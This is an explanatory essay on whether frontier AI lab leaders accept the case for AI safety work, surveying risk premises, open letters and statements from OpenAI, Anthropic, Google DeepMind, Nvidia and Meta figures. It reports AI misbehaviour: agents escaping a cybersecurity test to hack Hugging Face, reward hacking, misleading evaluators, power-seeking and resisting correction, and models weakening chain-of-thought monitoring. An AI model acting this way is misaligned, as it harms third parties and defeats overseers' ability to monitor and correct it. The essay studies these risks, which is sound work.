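# Whether AI Companies' Leaders and Researchers Accept the Case for AI Safety Work, and Where the Skeptics Stand

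## The argument for AI safety work and what it means to accept it

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety work is research and practice meant to keep advanced AI from causing severe harm, especially through misuse or loss of human control. The worry is about as old as the computer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, traces it to the computing pioneers Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good. Much of the work now happens inside frontier labs, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models. Leaders of several of these labs have warned that the technology could be catastrophic but continue to build it. Whether they accept the argument for safety work depends on what the argument is and what counts as accepting it.

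AI safety is a broad field. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) includes both assessing risk, from testing single systems to judging the danger of loss of control, and building systems, which covers defining what a system is for, designing it, and verifying that it works as specified. Any careful engineer would want much of this for any product. Part of this work is especially urgent because of the risk argument, which is that advanced AI could escape human control with catastrophic results and that work done now can lower the risk.

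### The four premises

The risk argument comes in many versions. Reduced to its parts, it has four premises:

1. Developers may build AI far more capable than people within decades, or sooner.
2. Nothing guarantees that such AI will do what its makers intend.
3. A failure could be catastrophic and irreversible.
4. Work done beforehand lowers the chance of failure.

The levels of capability in premise 1 are artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of them. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gave a typical case for expecting such systems soon. It argued that the computation used to train the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year, that more computation had predictably made models more capable, and that by simple extrapolation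 AI would match or exceed humans at most intellectual tasks within perhaps a decade.

Progress could speed up further through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same. For example, if a model writes the code that trains its successor, and the successor writes better training code than any human programmer, the next model would arrive sooner than if humans had worked alone. The premise does not depend on this loop, though. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a long analysis written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, puts little weight on it. Its argument requires only AI that makes plans, models the world well enough to represent the effects of gaining power over people, and outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion or military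 strategy.

Premise 2 is about alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Developers train modern systems instead of writing their behaviour line by line, and they cannot fully predict what the training will produce. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Its behaviour in training had fitted two goals equally well, "get the coin" and "go to that place", so the researchers could not tell from its perfect training record which one it had learned.

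This is called goal misgeneralisation, where a system draws the wrong general lesson from its training. Misalignment can also arise when developers reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In another experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but did not make the answers more accurate. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats these two routes to misalignment as separate claims, which is sensible because fixing one may not fix the other. Anthropic worried that both would get harder to catch as systems improve, much as a chess novice cannot spot a grandmaster's bad moves.

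An agent that walks past a coin harms nobody, so the argument needs a further step, called instrumental convergence, to reach premise 3. Almost any objective is easier to reach with more resources and without interference, so a capable system with the wrong objective would have reason to acquire resources and resist correction. Carlsmith compares this with a nuclear accident. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but a power-seeking AI system would also try to spread and resist containment, possibly with more skill than the people trying to contain it. Proponents therefore consider the failure potentially irreversible and call it an existential risk. The website *Existential Risk* defines the term as a threat of extinction, or of permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for desirable future development. Permanent loss of humanity's control over its future would count, even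 if everyone survived.

Experiments give this step weak support. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that would matter for loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication (a system copying itself to other computers). The overall verdict was "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the direction and quality of the evidence, not a probability. Most results pointed towards danger, but they came from artificial set-ups and may not carry over to real use. On situational awareness, a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, the evidence on balance pointed away from danger. Uuk and Koivula both work at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI's dangers, so they had no obvious motive to play the danger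 down. The evidence covers only systems available up to mid-2025 and is a poor guide to much more capable ones.

Premise 4 is easy to overlook because people who are alarmed by the first three tend to take it for granted. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued for it in *The OpenAI Mission* by pointing to the difficulty of adding security to the internet after the world had come to rely on it. Brockman concluded that people should address AGI's risks before anyone creates it. Bengio and colleagues are more guarded, writing that managing loss of control "could require substantial advance preparation". Neither argument shows that the preparation would work. Carlsmith's analysis expressly excludes the question of what can be done about the risk, so a reader could accept every step of it and still think that safety research is a waste of effort.

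### Putting a number on it

Carlsmith's own version has six steps, and they fit inside the first three premises above. By 2070, (1) building powerful, planning AI becomes feasible; (2) there are strong incentives to build it; (3) aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use; (4) some misaligned systems seek power in damaging ways; (5) this grows until humanity is permanently disempowered; and (6) that outcome is an existential catastrophe. Each step gets a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, and the product is the probability of the whole chain:

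P(catastrophe) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1–2) × … × P(6 given 1–5)

Because the probabilities of the six steps are multiplied, someone who thought each step 60% likely, given the ones before, would end up with a total just under 5%. Carlsmith's total was also about 5% in 2021, and had risen to more than 10% by May 2022. Carlsmith called the estimate "highly-unstable".

Such a figure is informally called p(doom), a person's estimated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. These estimates are hard to compare because Carlsmith's covers a single kind of failure up to a fixed year, while another person's may cover every way in which AI could ruin the future, with no end date. A p(doom) is also a bad measure of whether somebody accepts the risk argument. The premises are worded with "may" and "could", so a person can hold all four while thinking that things will probably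 go well. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the international report, argues that even a small probability deserves attention when the possible loss is so large. A person with a p(doom) of 90%, on the other hand, might deny premise 4. Anthropic considers this possibility in what it calls pessimistic scenarios, in which nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people. Technical safety research would fail, and the only safe course would be not to build such systems.

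### Saying it, believing it and acting on it

"Accepting" the argument can mean stating it in public, believing it, or acting as it recommends, and a person can do any one of these without the other two. The chief executive of a frontier lab might sign a letter warning of extinction because every rival has signed it, but privately find the idea far-fetched and change nothing at the company. An engineer there might put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten, tell nobody, and keep working to make the models more capable. A researcher might test those models for signs of deception because she enjoys the puzzles and the pay is good, while thinking the catastrophe is science fiction and never discussing it.

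Public statements are the easiest to document. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a one-sentence warning about extinction in May 2023, TIME reported. Belief is harder to establish. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, for more than thirty hours, told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series* in 2026 that Hassabis "really does care about safety". But Mallaby supported this with Hassabis's religious upbringing and a story about him listening politely to a layman's advice on AI at a children's party, which is weak evidence of his views on superintelligence.

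Statements people made when they had something to lose are stronger evidence of what they believe. Shane Legg, another of DeepMind's founders, used to raise AGI and its risks with job applicants at a time when many found the subject "completely bonkers", according to a 2023 profile in TIME. He did this partly to see how comfortable they were with strange ideas, so even this is imperfect evidence of conviction.

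Acting on the argument means giving something up for safety, such as money, computing power or time before a release. The four premises are compatible with both funding a research team and halting development altogether, so two people who believe all four can still disagree bitterly about how much sacrifice the argument requires.

### Other reasons to support safety work

Companies can also spend money on safety for reasons unrelated to AI escaping control. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects such as labour market disruption. They count loss of control as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability. A company worried only about criminals using its models for cyberattacks would still test the models for hacking skill, train them to refuse certain requests and monitor for abuse.

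Uuk and colleagues note that evaluations of persuasion and autonomous replication bear on both misuse and loss of control. Anthropic saw a need for a good deal of research on misuse, familiar faults such as toxic output, and the effects of automation even in an optimistic scenario where existing techniques are already largely enough for alignment. So a person can support a large safety budget while rejecting premise 4's case for work to prevent loss of control, and the size of a lab's safety team is, on its own, weak evidence of whether its leaders believe the risk argument.

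### The companies and their founding purposes

The most relevant companies are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their founders said safety was among their concerns, and their leaders have endorsed the warnings. Also relevant are Meta, Microsoft, Elon Musk's xAI, the chip designer Nvidia, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI and use it to solve humanity's problems. Legg went on to lead its technical AGI safety team. Google bought the company in 2014. According to Mallaby, every early lab began with people saying "we mustn't destroy humanity".

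Sam Altman, Musk and others launched OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity. Musk had already committed $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, and an account published by the World Economic Forum (2015) presented the new lab as an extension of his long-held worries about AI. Mallaby adds that Musk also wanted a rival to Google, having tried and failed to buy DeepMind.

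OpenAI (2015) discussed danger only briefly in its launch announcement, writing that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly". In copies of the announcement from that week, in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) and Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015), the founders wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website omits "safely" and ends that sentence at "as possible".

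Anthropic's founders, who had led the training of the language model GPT-3 at OpenAI, started the company in 2021 because they thought AI might have as large an effect as the industrial revolution and weren't "confident it will go well", as Anthropic later put it. They believed that serious safety research needs access to the most capable models, and therefore a company that can build them.

### Where skeptics leave the argument

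A skeptic, for present purposes, is someone who rejects the risk argument, one of its premises, or the priority that others give it. The main groups part from it at different points:

- Those who think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or will not for a very long time, deny premise 1.
- Those who expect developers to make AI do as intended through ordinary engineering deny premise 2.
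- Those who expect monitoring and human institutions to catch a failure before it becomes irreversible deny premise 3.
- Those who call safety work premature deny premise 4, at least for now, because they doubt that anyone can make a machine safe before knowing how it will work.
- Critics who put AI's present harms first need not deny any of the four. They object to the priority, on the ground that talk of a future apocalypse draws attention away from damage that AI companies are already doing.

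## Leaders who say they accept the risk: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Several leaders of these three labs described the danger before they had anything to sell, which is a good reason to think they mean it. In 2011, when DeepMind was about a year old, Legg told the blogger Alexander Kruel that AI was the biggest risk of the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. When Kruel asked how likely badly made AI was to wipe out humanity soon after reaching human level, Legg said maybe 5%, maybe 50%, because nobody had a good estimate.

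In February 2015, Altman wrote in a blog post, "Machine intelligence, part 1", that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He was then running Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, and OpenAI would not exist for another ten months. He added that such a machine could kill everyone without being malicious, since most goals could make use of resources that people are using. This is the instrumental convergence step of the risk argument in everyday words. The Future of Life Institute's review of what AI companies say about extreme risks lists another of Altman's remarks from 2015, that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world". He went on to say that there would be great companies in the meantime, so the remark was at least partly a joke.

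In 2016, as a researcher at Google, Amodei wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with Chris Olah, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and four others. They described five ways a machine-learning system could cause accidents. For instance, a cleaning robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to, or hide a mess to earn the reward for a clean room. They deliberately left out superintelligence. The paper is good evidence that Amodei accepted premise 2 (nothing guarantees that AI will do what its makers intend) in 2016, but little evidence of his views on extinction. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls that the lack of easy answers at the time raised the "haunting question" of whether to work in AI at all.

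Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public some of the founders' private emails, which can be better evidence of their views than public letters. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A month later he proposed that safety be a first-class requirement of the new lab. But Altman was seeking money from Musk, whose fear of AI was well known, so he had a reason to sound worried.

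An email from September 2017 is harder to explain that way. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, wrote to Musk and Altman for himself and Brockman. He objected that Musk's terms could give Musk sole control of AGI, when part of OpenAI's purpose was to avoid an AGI dictatorship. Sutskever and Brockman risked losing their most important backer by saying so. But they were worried about one person controlling the AI, which is a different risk from nobody being able to control it.

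### Three open letters

Between 2023 and 2025, lab leaders had three prominent chances to put their names to a public warning.

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023 called on every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. A frontier lab's leader who signed it would have been calling on their own company to pause that training.

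The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in California, published the one-sentence extinction statement in May 2023. Its signers agree that "mitigating" the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They therefore endorse premise 3 (a failure could be catastrophic and irreversible) and, because the sentence is about mitigating the risk, something like premise 4 (work done beforehand lowers the risk). The statement gives no probability or date and doesn't call for any specific action.

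The superintelligence statement of October 2025, again from the Future of Life Institute, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people had signed it when the Center for AI Safety described it in its newsletter. The newsletter also noted critics' complaint that the statement does not explain how a ban would work.

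| Lab | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No top leader | Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever, Wojciech Zaremba, Adam D'Angelo | None recorded |
| Anthropic | No top leader | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah | None recorded |
| Google DeepMind | No top leader | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Lila Ibrahim | None recorded |

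TIME noted at the time that the most powerful people at AI companies had not signed the pause letter. The Future of Life Institute lists Peng Zhang, chief executive of the Chinese lab Z.ai, as a signatory of the 2025 statement, but not the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

The leaders signed the text that asked nothing specific of them. They may want credit for concern without having to act on it, or they may accept the argument and think the remedy is wrong. Amodei says he holds the second position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because the models of the day were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That defence is weaker for October 2025, when models were considerably more capable.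 Amodei also objects to a halt at any date, on the grounds that authoritarian states must not be the first to build advanced AI.

### Altman's changes of tone

In 2023 Altman's language was still close to that of the 2015 post. He spoke of "lights out for all of us", wrote that OpenAI would proceed as if the risks were existential, and urged the Senate to require licences and outside audits. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, he, Brockman and Sutskever called for an international agency to reduce existential risk. They also discussed why anyone should build the technology at all, and their first reason was that they expected it to lead to a much better world.

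By 2025 Altman sounded more hopeful. He wrote in a post called "The Gentle Singularity" that living through the arrival of superintelligence would "feel impressive but manageable", partly because society adapts quickly. That year he also told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, though he had asked for much the same kind of government power two years earlier. The change of policy is more telling than the change of mood, because a person can honestly become more hopeful about alignment.

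OpenAI's official documents described the risks in gloomier terms than its chief executive did. In November 2025, *AI progress and recommendations* called the risks of superintelligence "potentially catastrophic" and raised the possibility that the whole field should slow down as it neared recursive self-improvement. *Our principles*, from April 2026, anticipated periods when the company would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious alignment problems "before proceeding further".

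Altman renewed his warnings in 2026. In July he said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In November he told the New York Times that control could pass to AI by accident or by design. He and Brockman agreed that handing over control would be a "terrible idea" but differed on the risks and safeguards, according to EconoTimes' summary of the interview, *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

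Altman sounded less worried about AI risk in 2025 and more worried in 2026, when AI agents began breaking into real companies. He may have been responding to evidence, or he may have been saying what was advantageous at the time. His statements alone cannot show which, so they are weaker evidence of what he believes than those of colleagues whose positions have changed less.

### Amodei's estimates and essays

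Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", and Axios repeated the figure in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* in September 2026. The estimate has no end date and covers more than loss of control. In January 2026 Amodei published a 38-page essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", that predicted a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). By June Amodei was complaining that political institutions were too slow, and *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared them to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

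Amodei had argued for building AI carefully, but in September he began arguing for building it more slowly, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which a large group of OpenAI agents escaped a cybersecurity test and hacked a company that hosts AI models. The incident did little economic damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

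The essay proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

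Anthropic committed to taking the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did. The other steps depend on other people. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders confirm they do. He does not mean that training stops.

Altman and Musk both responded favourably, but Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that the industry should not be policing itself, least of all under the guidance of Amodei, whose company was winning the race. Karpf was objecting to Amodei's remedy and his power, and was willing to grant for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern was genuine.

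By November Amodei sounded more optimistic than the 25% figure suggests. Amodei holds that developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, and rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. This view is compatible with the 25% figure if that figure was a forecast of how people would actually behave. A 25% risk that people can reduce is a strong reason to do safety work.

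### Hassabis and Legg

Google DeepMind's leaders have said less about slowing down. Hassabis argued in October 2023 that the world must not respond to AI as late as it had to climate change. In 2025 he likened AI to nuclear energy, which could do good but "could also be terribly destructive", put AGI a "handful of years away", and called deception by AI systems "incredibly dangerous". The Future of Life Institute, which collected these remarks, found that Google's leadership did not talk this way. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told a 2025 summit in Paris that the biggest risk could be missing out.

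In July 2026 Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a proposal for regulating frontier AI. Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella publicly praised it, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the heads of all three labs had, for the first time, publicly put similar diagnoses and prescriptions in writing. Legg went further and signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a staff statement from the same month, as did Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to SmarterX. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. Someone can support developing these tools without wanting to use them yet, so Legg's signature commits him to less than Amodei's September essay commits Amodei.

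### What OpenAI's chief scientist thinks is unsolved

Pachocki made the most detailed technical case for worry by a lab leader on 6 September 2026, the month of GPT-6 Astra's release. The case is persuasive evidence that he believes what he says, because much of it consists of admissions about his own company's methods.

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) distinguishes two kinds of alignment. Goal alignment is whether a system tries to do the task in front of it. Value alignment is whether it holds general principles and acts reasonably on them when its instructions conflict or it meets a situation unlike any in training. Pachocki considers value alignment more important in the long run and sees weaknesses in both main ways of training for it.

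Developers can reward good behaviour during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is scored on them. This works well on average but depends on the training covering the right situations. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents obeyed a rule against manipulating humans but broke into computer systems. Developers can also use training text to steer a model towards a well-behaved character. Enough later practice on very hard tasks can weaken that character, because the model learns to use good-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

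Since neither method is reliable, Pachocki thinks checking for misalignment may matter even more than preventing it. OpenAI's main approach has been to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Developers avoid rewarding or punishing that text, so the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. Pachocki reports that this check is getting weaker for three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers have to supervise. They are also better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any of it down.

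Pachocki concluded that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the labs shared safety standards. Yet in the same post, he says that OpenAI is directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He denies that the research community as a whole should choose this.

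### The joint paper on automated AI research

That month Pachocki also co-authored *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). His co-authors include Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. No author lists Google DeepMind as an affiliation.

An intelligence explosion, in this sense, compresses years of AI progress into months or less. It happens through recursive self-improvement, in which each new generation of AI serves as a larger and faster research workforce for developing the next. Anthropic reports that AI did 1% of the company's research and development work with no more than broad human oversight in March 2026, and 26% by August.

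Whether the loop speeds up or dies out depends on a race between the growing workforce and the growing difficulty of finding each new improvement. The paper expresses the balance as a number, r, the returns to research effort:

- r < 1: progress fades over time
- r = 1: progress continues at the same rate
- r > 1: progress accelerates

Estimates of r from historical data in three subfields of AI research centre on values between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range after full automation and there were no other bottlenecks, progress would be ten times faster than today within about 18 months.

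Research also needs computing power for experiments, and a shortage of it may well prevent an explosion. If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not set one off. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this point mixed and acknowledge that productivity gains have not yet reached the necessary threshold. They still want governments to develop ways of constraining an explosion, prepare society for one, and require companies to report how far they have automated their research.

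The paper says that people could lose control of AI and that this possibility warrants action. This position is cautious, but it covers more of the risk argument than the extinction statement did. The paper explains how control could be lost (for example, misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors) and calls for specific policies, some of which would bind the companies that employ its authors.

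### Christiano joins OpenAI's board

Paul Christiano, a co-author of "Concrete Problems" who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, in September 2026. The foundation announced that he also joined its safety and security committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI, and became a non-voting observer on the company's board.

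In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of catastrophe at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and wrote that the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. The figures imply that he expects the annual risk to grow, since they put it at nearly 6% in each of the second and third years if the first passes without catastrophe. He offered them as rough subjective estimates and did not claim to have a model behind them.

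Christiano argues that AI systems could fully automate AI research within several months to several years, after which six months might bring more algorithmic progress than the field had made in almost a decade. Developers also train agents to get as much reward as they can, which he thinks could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. If developers build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently and says "most people could die".

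Christiano says he holds no OpenAI equity, which would remove one motive for talking up the company's technology. He posted the statement on the forum LessWrong, where some readers accused him of lending his reputation to a company he should oppose. Others suspected that his new role had softened his language, which would mean his real view is bleaker than the one he published.

### Limits on how capable AI may become

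On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on how far AI may surpass people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) presents human control as both the reason to keep building AI and the reason to limit it. It quotes the proposal's two principles, that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that passing each threshold should "require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Altman and Brockman added that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

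A limit needs a measure, and theirs is perplexity, which Pachocki had put forward the week before. It captures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), it is:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token given the tokens before it) )

A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model scores lower. The quantity inside the brackets is the model's loss, so a limit on either loss or perplexity also limits the other. Pachocki made a real if modest sacrifice by publishing OpenAI's own scores, which he conceded gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

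The proposal has not yet required OpenAI to give anything up. It ties the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that it leaves open where that threshold should be, who would check compliance, and what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Downes called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh on the principle but about right for the current text, since no lab could violate it yet.

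Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agreed that, given the uncertainty about alignment, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". But he saw three problems with using loss to set a limit. Loss misses much of what makes models capable, because developers measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code. It is also easy to game. Finally, a limit based on loss would push labs to rely more on reinforcement learning, which the limit would not restrict.

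The last problem looks serious because Christiano and Pachocki both trace much of the danger to training that rewards agents for reaching hard goals. A cap on perplexity alone could therefore steer labs towards the kind of training that worries Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

### Where the leaders differ

All of these people accept premise 1, and by 2026 they were talking about timelines of years or months. On premise 2, Pachocki is the most specific about what could go wrong, and Amodei treats the Hugging Face incident as proof that this has already happened on a small scale.

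They differ more over premise 3. Christiano writes explicitly about permanent loss of control and mass death. Altman and Brockman speak of surrendering control but are vague about the consequences. Amodei's example in September was a wrecked internet, from which the world could recover, though he expected the scale of damage to keep growing as systems became more powerful. Hassabis has called AI potentially "terribly destructive" and compared it with other global dangers, but these remarks don't show whether he thinks the damage would be irreversible.

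Opinions differ most on how likely safety work is to succeed. Amodei is the most confident. He believes an extra year or two, if labs spent it on alignment, could "greatly reduce" the risk of something going seriously wrong, and that Anthropic should stop if it concluded that building AI safely was impossible. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, is less sure. He said in September that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Christiano thinks OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion", but that reducing it to an acceptable level would take domestic and international coordination.

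Pachocki is hopeful about better monitoring, but nobody yet has the underlying theory of how a model will apply what it learned in training to new situations. He thinks it unlikely that anyone will soon, "at least without the help of more powerful AI". On that view, extra time alone is not enough, because part of the alignment work cannot be done without the more powerful AI that makes it urgent.

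## Leaders who discount the risk or say little about it: Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Chinese labs

The heads of large AI companies other than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are less inclined to warn of catastrophe. Some deny the danger, while others accept that AI could get out of control but expect ordinary engineering, such as access controls, testing and an off switch, to deal with it. Still others have said almost nothing, which is poor evidence of what they believe.

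The journalist Garrison Lovely collected tech executives' statements on existential risk, mostly from before 2025, because the views of Big Tech's leaders had received little coverage. Several of those leaders discussed the risk again in 2026, and not all of them made the same argument as before.

### Jensen Huang's denial

Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, denies the risk most clearly. In 2023 the New Yorker writer Stephen Witt told him that a video of a robot sorting blocks had made human obsolescence seem near. Huang replied, "I know how it works, so there's nothing there", and compared the technology to a microwave oven. Witt found the same attitude among Huang's colleagues. When Witt wondered whether an AI might someday kill someone, the Nvidia executive Bryan Catanzaro answered that electricity kills people every year.

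Huang was a little more generous on a podcast in January 2026, when he called it "too simplistic" to dismiss either the optimists or the critics, Windows Central reported. But he also said that "doomer" stories had done a lot of damage. By May he was accusing some chief executives of having a "God complex" about the apocalypse (Ma, 2026, *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’*). In July he told Axios that the end of humanity was "complete nonsense". He thought that scaring workers and companies away from AI was the greater danger, and that governments shouldn't restrict a technology because of scenarios that had not happened. He added that some companies hoped for regulations "to their advantage".

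In September he offered a similar explanation for the alarm about AI and hacking. He told a Goldman Sachs conference that the industry was about to launch security products, and asked, "what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" But the Hugging Face hack had taken place two months earlier, and a warning can be correct even if the people giving it stand to profit.

Huang has a financial motive to discount the risk, since Nvidia sells more chips if AI grows quickly and with few restrictions. Erik Gordon, a business professor quoted in Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), nevertheless thinks he is "genuinely a techno-optimist". Huang's remarks have been consistent since 2023, which supports that view. Gordon also thinks Huang would be more credible if he addressed each fear and explained why it was exaggerated.

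Huang's closest approach to a technical argument is that he knows how AI works. Engineers do know how a neural network multiplies and adds its numbers, but that doesn't let them predict what a trained model will do. In 2023, Huang also told an audience that for AI to be safe, none should be able to learn "without a human in the loop". Anthropic has since handed a growing share of its own research to AI systems with only broad human oversight. This is close enough to what Huang warned against that he ought to find it worrying, though it is not quite the same.

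Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, expressed a similar view in 2018, calling the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped". In 2023 he said only that AI was much more likely to save people than to destroy them, which is consistent with accepting the whole risk argument.

### Mark Zuckerberg's change of argument

In 2016 an interviewer asked Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical. "More hysterical," he said. He thought machines would serve people by default "unless we really mess something up", and pointed out that people had built planes first and worked on flight safety afterwards.

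Zuckerberg had already tried to talk Musk out of such fears over dinner, with help from the AI researcher Yann LeCun and two others from the company. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, they explained that DeepMind's systems could score points in games like Pong but were useless for anything else, and that anyone could switch the game off. This was a fair description of AI at the time, but it was reassuring only if AI stayed that limited, and Zuckerberg no longer thinks it will.

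By April 2024 he claimed only that nothing the field would work on in the next year came close to an existential risk. In August 2026, in *The Future is for Everyone*, he predicted that people would be using superintelligence "in the next few years", so he accepts premise 1 (AI far more capable than people may come soon). But he found it "surprising" that AI developers' talk was "so filled with doom".

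Zuckerberg worries most that a few institutions will control superintelligence, so he wants to give everyone a superintelligent agent. *Mark Zuckerberg Is 'Skeptical' of Silicon Valley Approach to AI* (Knapp, 2026) reported that a month earlier he had called it "literally impossible" to build one benevolent superintelligence aligned with everybody at once. That is a good objection to putting a single system in charge of the world, but it leaves open whether developers can align a system with anybody at all. Giving everyone an agent balances power among people only if each agent does what its owner wants.

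Zuckerberg addressed that problem in a post on X in September 2026. He argued that labs have a "strong natural incentive" to align their models because nobody wants an agent that disobeys, and that they face liability if their models cause harm. He wrote that Meta had delayed its model Muse for several months to work on safety and security, without asking its rivals to do the same. The delay is better evidence than the argument because Meta lost time in a competitive market.

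Customers will abandon an agent that ignores them, but they have less reason to abandon one whose faults they can't see or whose faults hurt someone else. OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so there were no customers to abandon them. Liability gives a company a reason to protect outsiders, but only up to the amount it can pay, and no court could compensate anyone for a permanent loss of human control.

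### Alexandr Wang's warning

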